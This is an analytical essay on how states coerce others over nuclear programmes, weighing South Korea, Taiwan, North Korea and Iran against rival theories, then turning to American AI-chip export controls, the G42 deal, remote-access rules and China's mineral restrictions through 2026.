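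Suppose a project is worth 10 to rulers who would lose 100 if the promise failed, perhaps because a disarmed government would fall. If they are 90 per cent sure of the promise, *pL* must exceed 10 plus 10, or 20. If they are only 50 per cent sure, it must exceed 10 plus 50, or 60. A coercer that can inflict a loss of 40 would succeed in the first case if the target thought it more likely than not to carry out the threat, but would fail in the second even if the target were certain it would do so.

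The same numbers illustrate Pauly's assurance dilemma. Suppose the coercer can inflict a loss of 60 and the target puts the chance of this at 50 per cent. The expected loss is 30, enough to secure compliance when trust is at 90 per cent. The coercer then moves warships closer to look more serious, which raises the chance to 80 per cent and the expected loss to 48. But if the warships also convince the target that the coercer wants to overthrow it, and trust falls to 50 per cent, compliance requires an expected loss of more than 60. The target then refuses, even though it finds the threat more believable.

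Economic dependence raises *L*. Regime insecurity raises *E*, but that matters much less when *q* is high, which may be why an insecure ruler like Chun Doo-hwan could give up South Korea's programme while American troops protected him. An alliance affects several terms. It gives the patron something to withdraw and makes a bomb less valuable to a state that feels protected. But the state may worry more about complying if it thinks the patron will leave anyway.

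Coe argues that rewards should work under the same conditions as sanctions, because both make stopping a nuclear program more attractive relative to continuing it. He thinks offers failed with France and Pakistan because both countries expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped. Miller considers rewards important in the Iranian case and thinks a stronger formal alliance might have changed Pakistan's decision.

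Several scholars think trust in American promises has since declined. Bell and colleagues (2023) credit past successes partly to political consensus within the United States, which made its deals and commitments credible over the long term. In her introduction to the reviews of Miller's book, Elizabeth Saunders notes that a president is now tempted to abandon commitments made by the other party, as Trump did with the Iran agreement. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argued that the United States, which had once struggled to make its threats credible, now struggled to offer meaningful relief to countries that gave in.

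Governments may also have come to value nuclear weapons more. Miller (2024) says in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* that the war suggests a country needs nuclear weapons to be secure. He still thinks the outlook is less dire than it seems, because governments have managed several of the same dangers before.

### Rival accounts of who gives in

Four other accounts differ from Miller's about what matters most to whether threats work. Gerzhoy's work on West Germany mainly emphasizes a patron's threat to abandon an ally that relies on its troops.

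Lanoszka thinks the ally's underlying reliance on its patron matters more than overt coercion. Allies start seeking nuclear weapons when they doubt that the patron will defend them, especially after it withdraws troops. Once a programme is under way, the patron's threats to abandon the ally tend to confirm those doubts. The patron has a better chance of stopping the programme if the ally also relies on it for money, fuel and technology.

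Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) looks at how rulers stay in power at home. Some depend on economic growth through exports and foreign investment, and a nuclear programme would frighten away customers and lenders. Others rely on protected industries, the armed forces and nationalism, so isolation hurts them less and may even help them. Her theory implies that the outward-looking rulers would avoid nuclear weapons without much need for threats.

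Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that a state builds a bomb only if it has a serious security reason and an opportunity. In their account, a state without a reliable protector may have the reason, but if it is weak, its enemies can launch a preventive war before it finishes. A weak state with a protector is safer from attack, but the protector gains leverage because it can threaten to withdraw protection while the programme is unfinished.

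Applied to the four main cases, the accounts imply roughly the following.

| Account | South Korea | Taiwan | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and dependence (Miller) | Yields once it sees that the threat is real | Yields for the same reason | Resists American sanctions | Resists American sanctions, but may yield to broader ones |
| Threatened abandonment (Gerzhoy) | Yields if it fears losing American troops | Yields more readily before 1979 than after | Could yield to China, but not to the United States | Has no patron to fear losing |
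| Reliance on the patron (Lanoszka) | Starts after a troop withdrawal and yields over reactors and loans | Yields over fuel, loans and arms | Feels less secure as Soviet support ends | Falls largely outside a theory of alliances |
| Outward-looking rulers (Solingen) | Gives up the bomb to protect exports | Gives up the bomb to protect exports | Accepts isolation and continues | Bargains when politicians who want foreign trade gain influence |
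| Security and preventive war (Debs and Monteiro) | Yields because it would be exposed without protection | Yields because China might attack | Succeeds only if attacking it would cost too much | Stops short of a bomb or risks an attack |

Solingen's account does not explain the start of the South Korean programme well. Park was building an export economy when he ordered the 890 Project, and he seems to have been more worried about the withdrawal of an American division than about foreign customers. Lanoszka explains that decision better. He also explains why American officials made their firmest threat about the Kori-2 loan, though Gerzhoy could reply that Park thought of the troops whenever the Americans mentioned the wider relationship.

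Taiwan's final shutdown in 1988 is harder for Gerzhoy to explain. The United States had already withdrawn its troops and ended the defence treaty, so it had much less protection left to take away. It could still cut off arms and reactor fuel, and Miller and Lanoszka can both explain why that was enough. Debs and Monteiro would add that Taiwan had to fear a Chinese attack if China learned of the programme, a prospect that also frightened Chang Hsien-yi into helping the CIA.

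North Korea was weak, and the United States considered attacking it in 1994, but war carried serious risks. Much of Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, so an attack could have led to the deaths of a very large number of South Koreans. China's interest in keeping the North Korean state alive added to the danger. These risks make the case weaker evidence against the preventive-war theory than it first appears. Gerzhoy's theory implies that China had the leverage to stop the programme, but it can't explain why China chose not to use that leverage fully.

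Debs and Monteiro published their book eight years before the strikes on Iran, so the strikes are a better test of their theory than events they already knew about. Iran was much weaker than the United States and had no ally willing to fight for it, and its enemies attacked after it came close to a bomb. Solingen's theory better explains the 2015 agreement, which followed the election of a president who had promised sanctions relief. However, the much heavier sanctions of 2012 might have produced a deal under another president too.

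Miller's account probably fits the four cases best overall, but he used South Korea and Taiwan as case studies when he developed it, and Solingen studied all four countries in her book. Their theories should fit cases they had already studied, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Only Iran since 2018 offers much new evidence, and Iran depended so little on the United States that we can't learn from it whether dependent states still yield.

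### Small numbers, secret threats and early starts

With three successes in 22 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 35 per cent, even on the generous assumption that the cases were independent. Most published estimates for threats of all kinds fall within that range, so the figures don't show that nuclear programmes are unusually hard to stop. Reclassifying one or two cases would also change the success rate considerably.

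Governments often make their most effective threats in private. Chiang gave way within days of receiving Vance's 1978 letter to Taiwan, but the letter stayed secret until 2015, so a researcher working from public records would have missed it. Failed threats are more likely to become public, because the coercer then has to impose sanctions openly. The known cases may therefore understate how often threats succeed. But they may also omit private threats that the coercer quietly dropped when the target ignored them.

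Even a complete record of threats would leave the effect of dependence uncertain, because dependence is partly a result of alliance. The United States sends troops and aid to countries it wants to protect, and a protected country has less need for a bomb. Dependent states may therefore have held back because they felt safe rather than because they feared sanctions. Miller's comparison over time helps separate the two explanations, since South Korea and Taiwan both started programmes while under American protection, so protection alone was not enough to stop them. But dependence can also reflect shared interests that no measure of trade, aid and troops fully captures.

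Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, observes that there has been little systematic comparison of the tools used against active programmes. Some of those tools may provoke a dangerous reaction. How far a programme has got when the pressure begins also matters. In the illustrative inequality, a contract for a plant might be worth 10 to a government and a finished arsenal 60. With trust at 90 per cent and the same possible loss of 100, the expected punishment would have to exceed 20 for the government to cancel the contract and 70 for it to give up the arsenal.

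Miller's statistics compare states that never started a weapons program with states that had already begun one, so part of the difference he attributes to dependence may come from how far the programs had advanced when the states were threatened. Few cases separate the two effects. Libya was isolated but gave up equipment it had mostly not assembled. Pakistan relied on American aid at times and kept the weapons it had finished. Both outcomes suggest that a dependent state with a working arsenal might be harder to coerce than an isolated one with mostly unassembled equipment.

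## How much leverage the United States still has over its allies

According to Highsmith (2023), the United States last had to sanction a friendly government for pursuing nuclear weapons in 1998, after the Indian and Pakistani tests, so no recent case shows whether an ally would still yield to the pressure that made Park Chung-hee cancel his French plant. But we can compare what Washington could withhold from South Korea then with what it could withhold now.

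### South Korea in 1975 and today

| | Mid-1970s | Today |
|---|---|---|
| American troops in South Korea | Just over 40,000 | About 28,500 |
| Aid | $1.5 billion in military aid promised for 1971–75 | None; South Korea pays roughly $1 billion a year towards the cost of the troops |
| Share of South Korean exports going to the United States | About 30 per cent (1975) | About 19 per cent (2024) |
| Working power reactors | None, with the first under construction by an American firm | More than two dozen, most of them South Korean designs |
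| Reactors sold abroad | None | Four to the United Arab Emirates and two to the Czech Republic |

In 1975, Washington threatened to withhold $249 million in credits and guarantees for South Korea's Kori-2 reactor, equal to almost 5 per cent of the country's export earnings that year. A threat of the same size relative to exports would today have to involve more than $30 billion, far more than any reactor loan.

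A 2013 study used several hundred declassified documents to trace American efforts in the 1970s to stop nuclear sales to South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil. It concluded that the United States no longer had the leverage it once got from supplying nuclear technology, financing and fuel. At the start of the 1970s, American government plants enriched nearly all the reactor fuel used outside the communist countries. Russia is now the largest supplier of enrichment, and the only large commercial plant in the United States belongs to a European company, Urenco.

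This leverage was already weakening when Park gave way. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new long-term orders for enrichment and made almost half of its existing requests conditional, which damaged its reputation as a reliable supplier. American pressure over fuel also had limited effect on Brazil, which was buying enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany, because the deal promised to let Brazil fuel its own reactors. In April 1977 West Germany decided to license the exports. Cleary, who compares these cases with the Shah's Iran, thinks the record gives little reason for optimism that the United States can talk countries out of making nuclear fuel.

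The United States now needs South Korean reactor builders too. In October 2026, an American official in South Korea called the country's companies "almost mandatory" partners in building reactors in the United States and elsewhere (Park 2026). The official also said the United States had invested about $3 billion in enrichment capacity, which might eventually restore some of its influence over fuel.

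The 2013 study's conclusion is about nuclear leverage, but the United States has other kinds. South Korea's exports to the United States were worth about 7 per cent of its economy in 1975 and are worth about the same now, because it trades much more than it did then. South Korea also relies on American weapons, and the Glenn Amendment would require the president to end arms sales to it if it tested a nuclear bomb. Washington could probably still do South Korea as much economic harm as in 1975, but it would have to impose tariffs or withhold arms sales, which would also hurt American companies.

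### Sanctions and broken promises

Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States has weakened its sanctions by punishing countries that have already made concessions, and he cites Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran. Critics often blame overuse instead.

All four of his examples are adversaries. An ally may well look at how the United States has treated agreements with other countries, but its own experience of the alliance should matter more.

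Miller suggests consulting Congress more closely, so that a later government is less likely to undo a deal, and using export credits to deliver the promised benefits quickly. He also advises Washington to put nonproliferation ahead of its other disputes with the country concerned. Washington has done almost the opposite in its recent dealings with South Korea.

### South Korea's renewed bomb debate

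In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration. In it, the United States promised to consult South Korea on nuclear planning and to send a nuclear-armed submarine to visit the country, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

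Polling by the East Asia Institute, a Seoul research institute, suggests that this reassured South Koreans for about a year. Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026) reports that support for a South Korean bomb fell from 69.6 per cent in 2022 to 58.5 per cent after the declaration. It rose to 71.4 per cent in 2024, as North Korea and Russia grew closer, and was 69.1 per cent in July 2026.

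The institute asked whether people would support a bomb "if the North Korean nuclear threat persists". Many might answer differently if the question mentioned sanctions or the loss of American troops. But fear of North Korea doesn't explain all of the support. A Gallup Korea poll in August 2026 found 65 per cent in favour of a bomb and 30 per cent against. According to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026), 58 per cent of those who did not think North Korea might start a war still wanted one. Support was lower among the ruling party's supporters than the opposition's, but still reached 60 per cent.

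A survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, found that if either Japan or South Korea moved first, support for nuclear weapons could rise rapidly in the other (Dang, 2026, *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*).

### Enrichment, submarines and $350 billion

In 1975, the United States tried to keep South Korea from reprocessing. In November 2025, it agreed to support a process that could lead to both reprocessing and enrichment for civilian use, and it approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines (The Straits Times, *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*). The joint fact sheet containing these commitments, agreed by President Trump and President Lee Jae Myung, also covered tariff concessions and $350 billion of South Korean investment (Ji, 2026, *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on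 two powers in Washington*).

Trump's promises to South Korea gave the United States new benefits it could withhold. The two countries' current nuclear agreement, which runs until 2035, bars reprocessing and requires American consent for enrichment below 20 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea, US agree to accelerate nuclear cooperation discussions*. The submarines would need a separate agreement because their fuel has a military use.

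The United States has used this leverage mostly to get investment. Disputes over that investment delayed the first nuclear talks until June 2026, and when the two sides agreed in May to hold them, the State Department also pressed South Korea to remove barriers to American companies (Shin, 2026, *South Korea, U.S. to begin nuclear submarine talks*). South Korea's National Security Office has acknowledged that investment delays then held up further security talks. The two governments had not scheduled a second round by the end of October, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026).

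The prospect of American help with nuclear submarines may still restrain South Korea, because a government that wants submarine fuel has a reason to discourage demands for a bomb. Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state, warned in June that talk of nuclear weapons could complicate the submarine negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Shim, a researcher at the Asan Institute in Seoul, advises the government to keep affirming its commitment to nonproliferation and to avoid premature talk of "independent fuel procurement".

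But an enrichment plant would later reduce American leverage, because South Korea would depend less on imported fuel and would be closer to a weapon. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

South Korea has told the IAEA that it plans to make its own submarine fuel from imported uranium enriched to 20 per cent or less, but it has not named a supplier. Normal inspections would stop while the uranium was in military use, so South Korea and the agency began talks in October on other arrangements. Cho reports in *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards* that at the IAEA's November board meeting, China objected that all member states should decide how the agency monitors the fuel, while the United States defended the agency's right to negotiate.

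### Germany's doubts about American protection

When West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, it said it expected NATO and the American nuclear guarantee to continue. Payne finds that many German commentators now doubt the guarantee. They worry much more about Trump's attitude to Europe than about whether the United States has enough suitable weapons, so some propose waiting for the next president.

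In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced talks with President Macron of France on a European nuclear deterrent within NATO. Some members of the far-right party Alternative for Germany want German nuclear weapons. Brigadier General Frank Pieper, who directs strategy at the armed forces' leadership academy, has said that Germany needs its own tactical nuclear weapons. One poll found the public evenly split, though others found a majority against.

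Payne doubts that Germany will leave the treaty under present conditions, but he thinks a greater Russian threat and a weaker American commitment could change that. Sharing a French deterrent would be less drastic than building a German one, but it would still reduce American leverage because Germany would have another protector.

He advises the United States to stop making dismissive remarks about its allies while still demanding that they spend more on defence. Blankenship (2024) sees a risk in that demand, because allies that can defend themselves can also more easily ignore American wishes. A richer and better-armed South Korea would have less reason than Park did to fear losing the American division.

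### What threats of abandonment do to allies

Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign policy specialists from sixteen European NATO members answered an anonymous survey about how they would react to American threats. About half were serving or former officials. Each rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), then rated it again under four imaginary scenarios in random order.

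Average support began at 1.9 and rose to 2.35 in the two scenarios where the American president either refused to defend the country or withdrew all US forces from it. If the president refused to defend the country unless it spent more on defence, support was 2.18. If the country doubled its defence spending without any American threat, support was 2.06, an increase that was barely statistically significant. Nearly half the respondents said the alliance with the United States was the most important reason their government had no nuclear weapons programme.

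This modestly supports the idea that fear of abandonment makes allies want a bomb, but even in the worst scenarios the average response stayed below 3, the neutral point. The sample was also small and unrepresentative, and some respondents may have exaggerated their interest in a bomb to discourage the United States from leaving. However, serving and former officials, who had more reason to exaggerate, reported no more interest than the others. A similar survey of South Korean elites suggests comparable effects.

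In the survey, conditional threats did less harm than unconditional ones. Blankenship (2025), in *Achieving Burden-Sharing*, similarly distinguishes between the United States reducing what it will do for its allies and threatening to abandon them unless they contribute more. But the survey's conditional threat was about defence spending. The survey did not cover a threat to leave because an ally had started a nuclear programme, which is the threat that matters for Gerzhoy's theory.

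A patron's threat may backfire by making its ally value a bomb more. In the illustrative inequality, an ally values a bomb at 10, would lose 100 if its patron broke its promise, and is 90 per cent sure that the patron will keep it. The ally gives up its programme if the expected punishment exceeds 20. The patron now threatens to withdraw its troops, which raises the expected punishment from 15 to 40. If the threat also makes the bomb worth 25 to the ally and lowers its trust to 80 per cent, the punishment would have to exceed 45, so the ally keeps its programme.

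A patron can reduce this risk by threatening something other than its protection, as American officials did when they focused on the Kori-2 loan. This is harder now that nuclear financing and fuel provide less leverage, though tariffs may partly replace them. It would also help if the ally had no other reason to expect abandonment. In October 2026 the American and South Korean defence ministers postponed their annual security meeting until early 2027. The Korea Times' *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to American scheduling difficulties caused by military operations elsewhere. The ministers reaffirmed the alliance, but an ally that already has doubts may give such delays too much weight.

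### Exposed allies without bombs

Despite this talk, South Korea and Germany have not built nuclear weapons. CSIS's *What Allies Want* notes that several allies have become more interested in programmes of their own, but that extended deterrence, the American promise to defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary, has so far dissuaded them. They may also have held back for reasons that have little to do with the United States, such as the cost of a bomb or respect for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

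South Korea would take a serious risk by starting to build nuclear weapons. North Korea already has dozens of warheads, and South Korea might lose American protection before it had a usable arsenal of its own, when it most needed that protection. It also generates nearly a third of its electricity from nuclear power and imports the uranium. The United States no longer dominates the fuel market, but the main suppliers have agreed to require full inspection of their customers' nuclear facilities, so a South Korea that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not easily replace American fuel with French fuel.

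An American president who wanted to punish South Korea for building a bomb would probably have public support. The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans opposed a South Korean bomb, although 58 per cent backed the submarines.

These dangers are a good reason to expect South Korea not to build nuclear weapons while it still has some trust in the United States. They would deter it less if American troops left anyway, because it would then have less protection to lose. They would also deter it less if it had its own enrichment plant, because it could then build a weapon sooner and would be exposed for less time.

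## Chips and cloud access as instruments of pressure, 2022–2026

The United States once dominated the market for reactor fuel and now has a comparable position in AI chips. Since October 2022 it has used that position to hold back China and to influence whose equipment its partners buy. China has responded partly with its own export controls on minerals that chipmakers need.

### Which government can cut off what

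Some stages of the AI supply chain have so few suppliers that one or two governments can close them.

| Stage | Main companies | Governments that can cut off supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, and the United States because TSMC uses American tools |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, and to some extent the United States because the machines contain American parts |
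| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |
| Gallium and some other minerals | Chinese producers | China |

The foreign direct product rule applies American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. The United States used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, extended the approach to more foreign chipmaking tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau exempted tools from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own restrictions, but not tools from South Korea or Taiwan. At the same time, it brought high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside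 an AI processor, under American control, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes.

Taiwan and South Korea could in principle block access to their own stages of the chip supply chain against American wishes. But both rely on American weapons, so they would risk a lot by trying.

A chip shipment gives the supplier less lasting control than a fuel contract. A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, but a data centre keeps working after its chips arrive, so the supplier's main threat is to withhold the next generation. A provider of rented computing, however, can cut off access at once. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) calls this a "kill switch" and cites Planet Labs, an American satellite company that withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request. That case involved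 images, not computing, but it shows that an American company may cut off a service when its government asks.

### The controls on China and the allies who joined them

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. It also warned that it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments stopped American officials from checking how the companies used the goods, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

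These controls were closer to denial than to coercion. Washington wanted China to have fewer advanced chips, and it named no change in policy that China could make to have the controls lifted.

The United States needed Dutch and Japanese help to close gaps in its equipment controls, much as it needed French and Canadian help to pressure South Korea in 1975. The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. In 2023 it also restricted some older models, and Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The United States widened its own list that October, apparently to match them (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023)).

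The October 2023 update also closed a gap in the chip rules. The original rules had relied partly on how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia could sell China chips with slower connections. The new rules used computing power relative to chip size. Because Chinese buyers were getting chips through other countries, the United States also extended its licensing requirement to 43 countries. This anti-smuggling measure gave Washington leverage over two middle powers that wanted to build very large data centres, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

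### The ranking of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to set terms for AI exports to almost every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, France and Germany, could buy chips almost freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including Israel, Poland, India and the UAE, received a national allowance, although approved data-centre companies could get separate allowances. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

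The standard national allowance through 2027 equaled about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. By the estimate given earlier, 29,000 H100s could complete a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run in 100 days. A country in the middle group could therefore have trained a model at California's legal threshold, but it would have fallen far behind American companies installing hundreds of thousands of chips.

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. European Union officials feared losing access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Their fear had some basis, since the top group left out most EU members. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the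 rule. The rule was the broadest attempt so far to limit how much compute middle powers could have, but because it was not enforced, it doesn't show how they would have responded.

### What G42 gave up and what it received

In AI, the closest parallel to a dependent partner yielding is the case of G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser, so pressure on the company is in effect pressure on the government.

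American officials and members of Congress worried that G42's ties to China would let American technology leak, and they wanted the company to stop using Chinese equipment, especially Huawei's. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. A House subcommittee chairman had similarly put South Korea's reactor loan in doubt in 1975. It is less clear what officials threatened in private, but G42 knew that the United States could refuse to license chip sales to it.

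G42 promised American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Its promise to break with Huawei cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in 2024, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board.

The chips took longer. In 2025 the United States at first let American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, but not Emirati ones, use advanced chips in the UAE. In November it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, or their equivalent, for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company that had publicly promised not to buy from Huawei. Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) valued the deals at about $1 billion.

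In July 2026 the United States went further and let the UAE government and approved companies receive AI chips without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have this status only until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply for approval again, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The deadline preserves some American leverage, because G42 will need more chips after that date.

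Outsiders can verify little about compliance with the chip deals. The Commerce Department made the 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said it would keep monitoring compliance, and it has an export control officer in the UAE. But people familiar with the deals would not describe the security conditions, and a promise to remove Chinese equipment is hard to check without inspecting the data centres. By contrast, when Taiwan gave up reprocessing in 1977, American scientists gained unlimited access to its nuclear facilities.

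The UAE also had more to offer than Taiwan or South Korea. It had pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, and it reaffirmed a commitment to match its own data-centre projects with investment in American ones, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) notes. The same announcement cites the UAE's support in the war against Iran. So G42's concession on Huawei was part of a larger exchange in which the United States also wanted money and military help. Washington would probably have found it harder to refuse the chips in July 2026 than in 2024.

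G42 did not give up an AI project. The United States asked it to change suppliers, and in return gave it enough compute for a frontier-scale training run. If each of the 35,000 processors approved for G42 in 2025 is at least twice as fast as an H100, together they could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about six weeks.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The Commerce Department released its latest rule on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and left the following requirements for the most advanced chips.

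| Buyer or destination | Requirement |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and countries under American arms embargoes, and companies based there wherever they operate | Licence |
| Other countries on the earlier licensing list | Licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence since November 2026, except for American companies that report their shipments |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence, except for the government and approved companies |
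| Data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China or another embargoed country | Licence since November 2026 |
| Most American allies, including South Korea, Japan and Germany | No general licence requirement |

The main change is that a data centre now needs permission to rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Previously, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still use them through data centres in other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user.

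That amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate used above, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A Chinese company can still rent enough for research or a modest service, but not enough to train a frontier model. It can't easily get around the limit by splitting one job across several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

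The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, so their owner needs a new authorisation to start renting them to a restricted customer (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). As with its veto over reprocessing spent fuel in South Korea, the United States is claiming a say in what happens to its goods after delivery. The rule might fail for legal reasons. The Commerce Department had earlier asked Congress to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

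The Commerce Department also threatened governments, saying it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies. About a week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The published threat can't have caused that announcement, though Malaysia may have expected it.

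### Did the controls slow China or push it to make its own chips?

China is the closest parallel to an adversary hardening under pressure, and the best evidence is what happened when the United States relaxed its controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this official in January. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the American government would collect 25 per cent.

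The Chinese government told its companies to stop buying Nvidia's H200 chips, except in special circumstances. By May the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but no chips had shipped, and Nvidia's chief executive described its share of the Chinese market, once about 95 per cent, as essentially zero (Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*). China later let some through. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related products to China in the quarter ending in October, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China without explaining why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

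Chinese companies had ordered about two million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026), so a lack of demand is unlikely to explain this refusal. The Chinese government seems to have accepted slower progress in AI to give Chinese chipmakers customers.

Those chipmakers were still far from replacing Nvidia. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese producers planned to triple the country's output in 2026. If Huawei tripled its own, it would make at most 600,000 chips, less than a third of the number of H200s that Chinese companies had ordered. Chinese chips were better suited to running finished models than to training large ones, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval,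 China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. One analyst estimated that about 60 per cent of China's leading models depended on Nvidia hardware.

Chinese models improved quickly despite the controls. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from about 9 per cent in January 2024 to under 2 per cent in February 2025. This is weak evidence that the controls failed, because Chinese developers had bought Nvidia chips before the controls tightened and could rent others abroad. DeepSeek, the best known of these developers, reportedly smuggled in many chips. American officials also accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, which would let them catch up with less compute. The ranking may miss differences in how well models handle long, difficult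 work, and the gap may have changed since early 2025.

Disagreement about the controls is mostly about their long-run effects. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought that selling China chips would keep it dependent and discourage it from developing its own. By contrast, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, want to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access as broadly as possible. They suggest that the chokepoints might last five to ten years, but they say an AI model wrote most of the section containing that estimate, so it deserves little weight.

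The evidence so far goes against Sacks's prediction. China turned down much of the dependence the United States offered, and reportedly required new chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Selling chips freely from the start might have worked better, because the offer came after three years of changing American rules, and Chinese leaders had good reason to expect that a later president, or the same one, would cut them off again. Iran had similarly demanded a guarantee in 2021 that the next American president would keep the nuclear deal.

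China wanted its own chips before the controls began. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published an industrial plan with self-sufficiency targets in 2015. As with North Korea's bomb, outside pressure probably added urgency and money to an effort the government had already begun. The controls seem to have slowed Chinese AI in the short run by keeping its companies from getting the chips they wanted, and to have made it more likely that China will eventually do without American chips.

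### China's mineral controls

China can also apply pressure. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It began restricting exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its new rules on chipmaking tools and memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. The ban caused shortages, and some companies rerouted shipments through other countries (Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025)).

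China restricted exports of seven rare earth elements in April 2025. It widened the restrictions in October, a few days after the United States issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Under a truce agreed at the end of October, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its newest rare-earth restrictions (Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026)). China suspended its gallium ban a little later.

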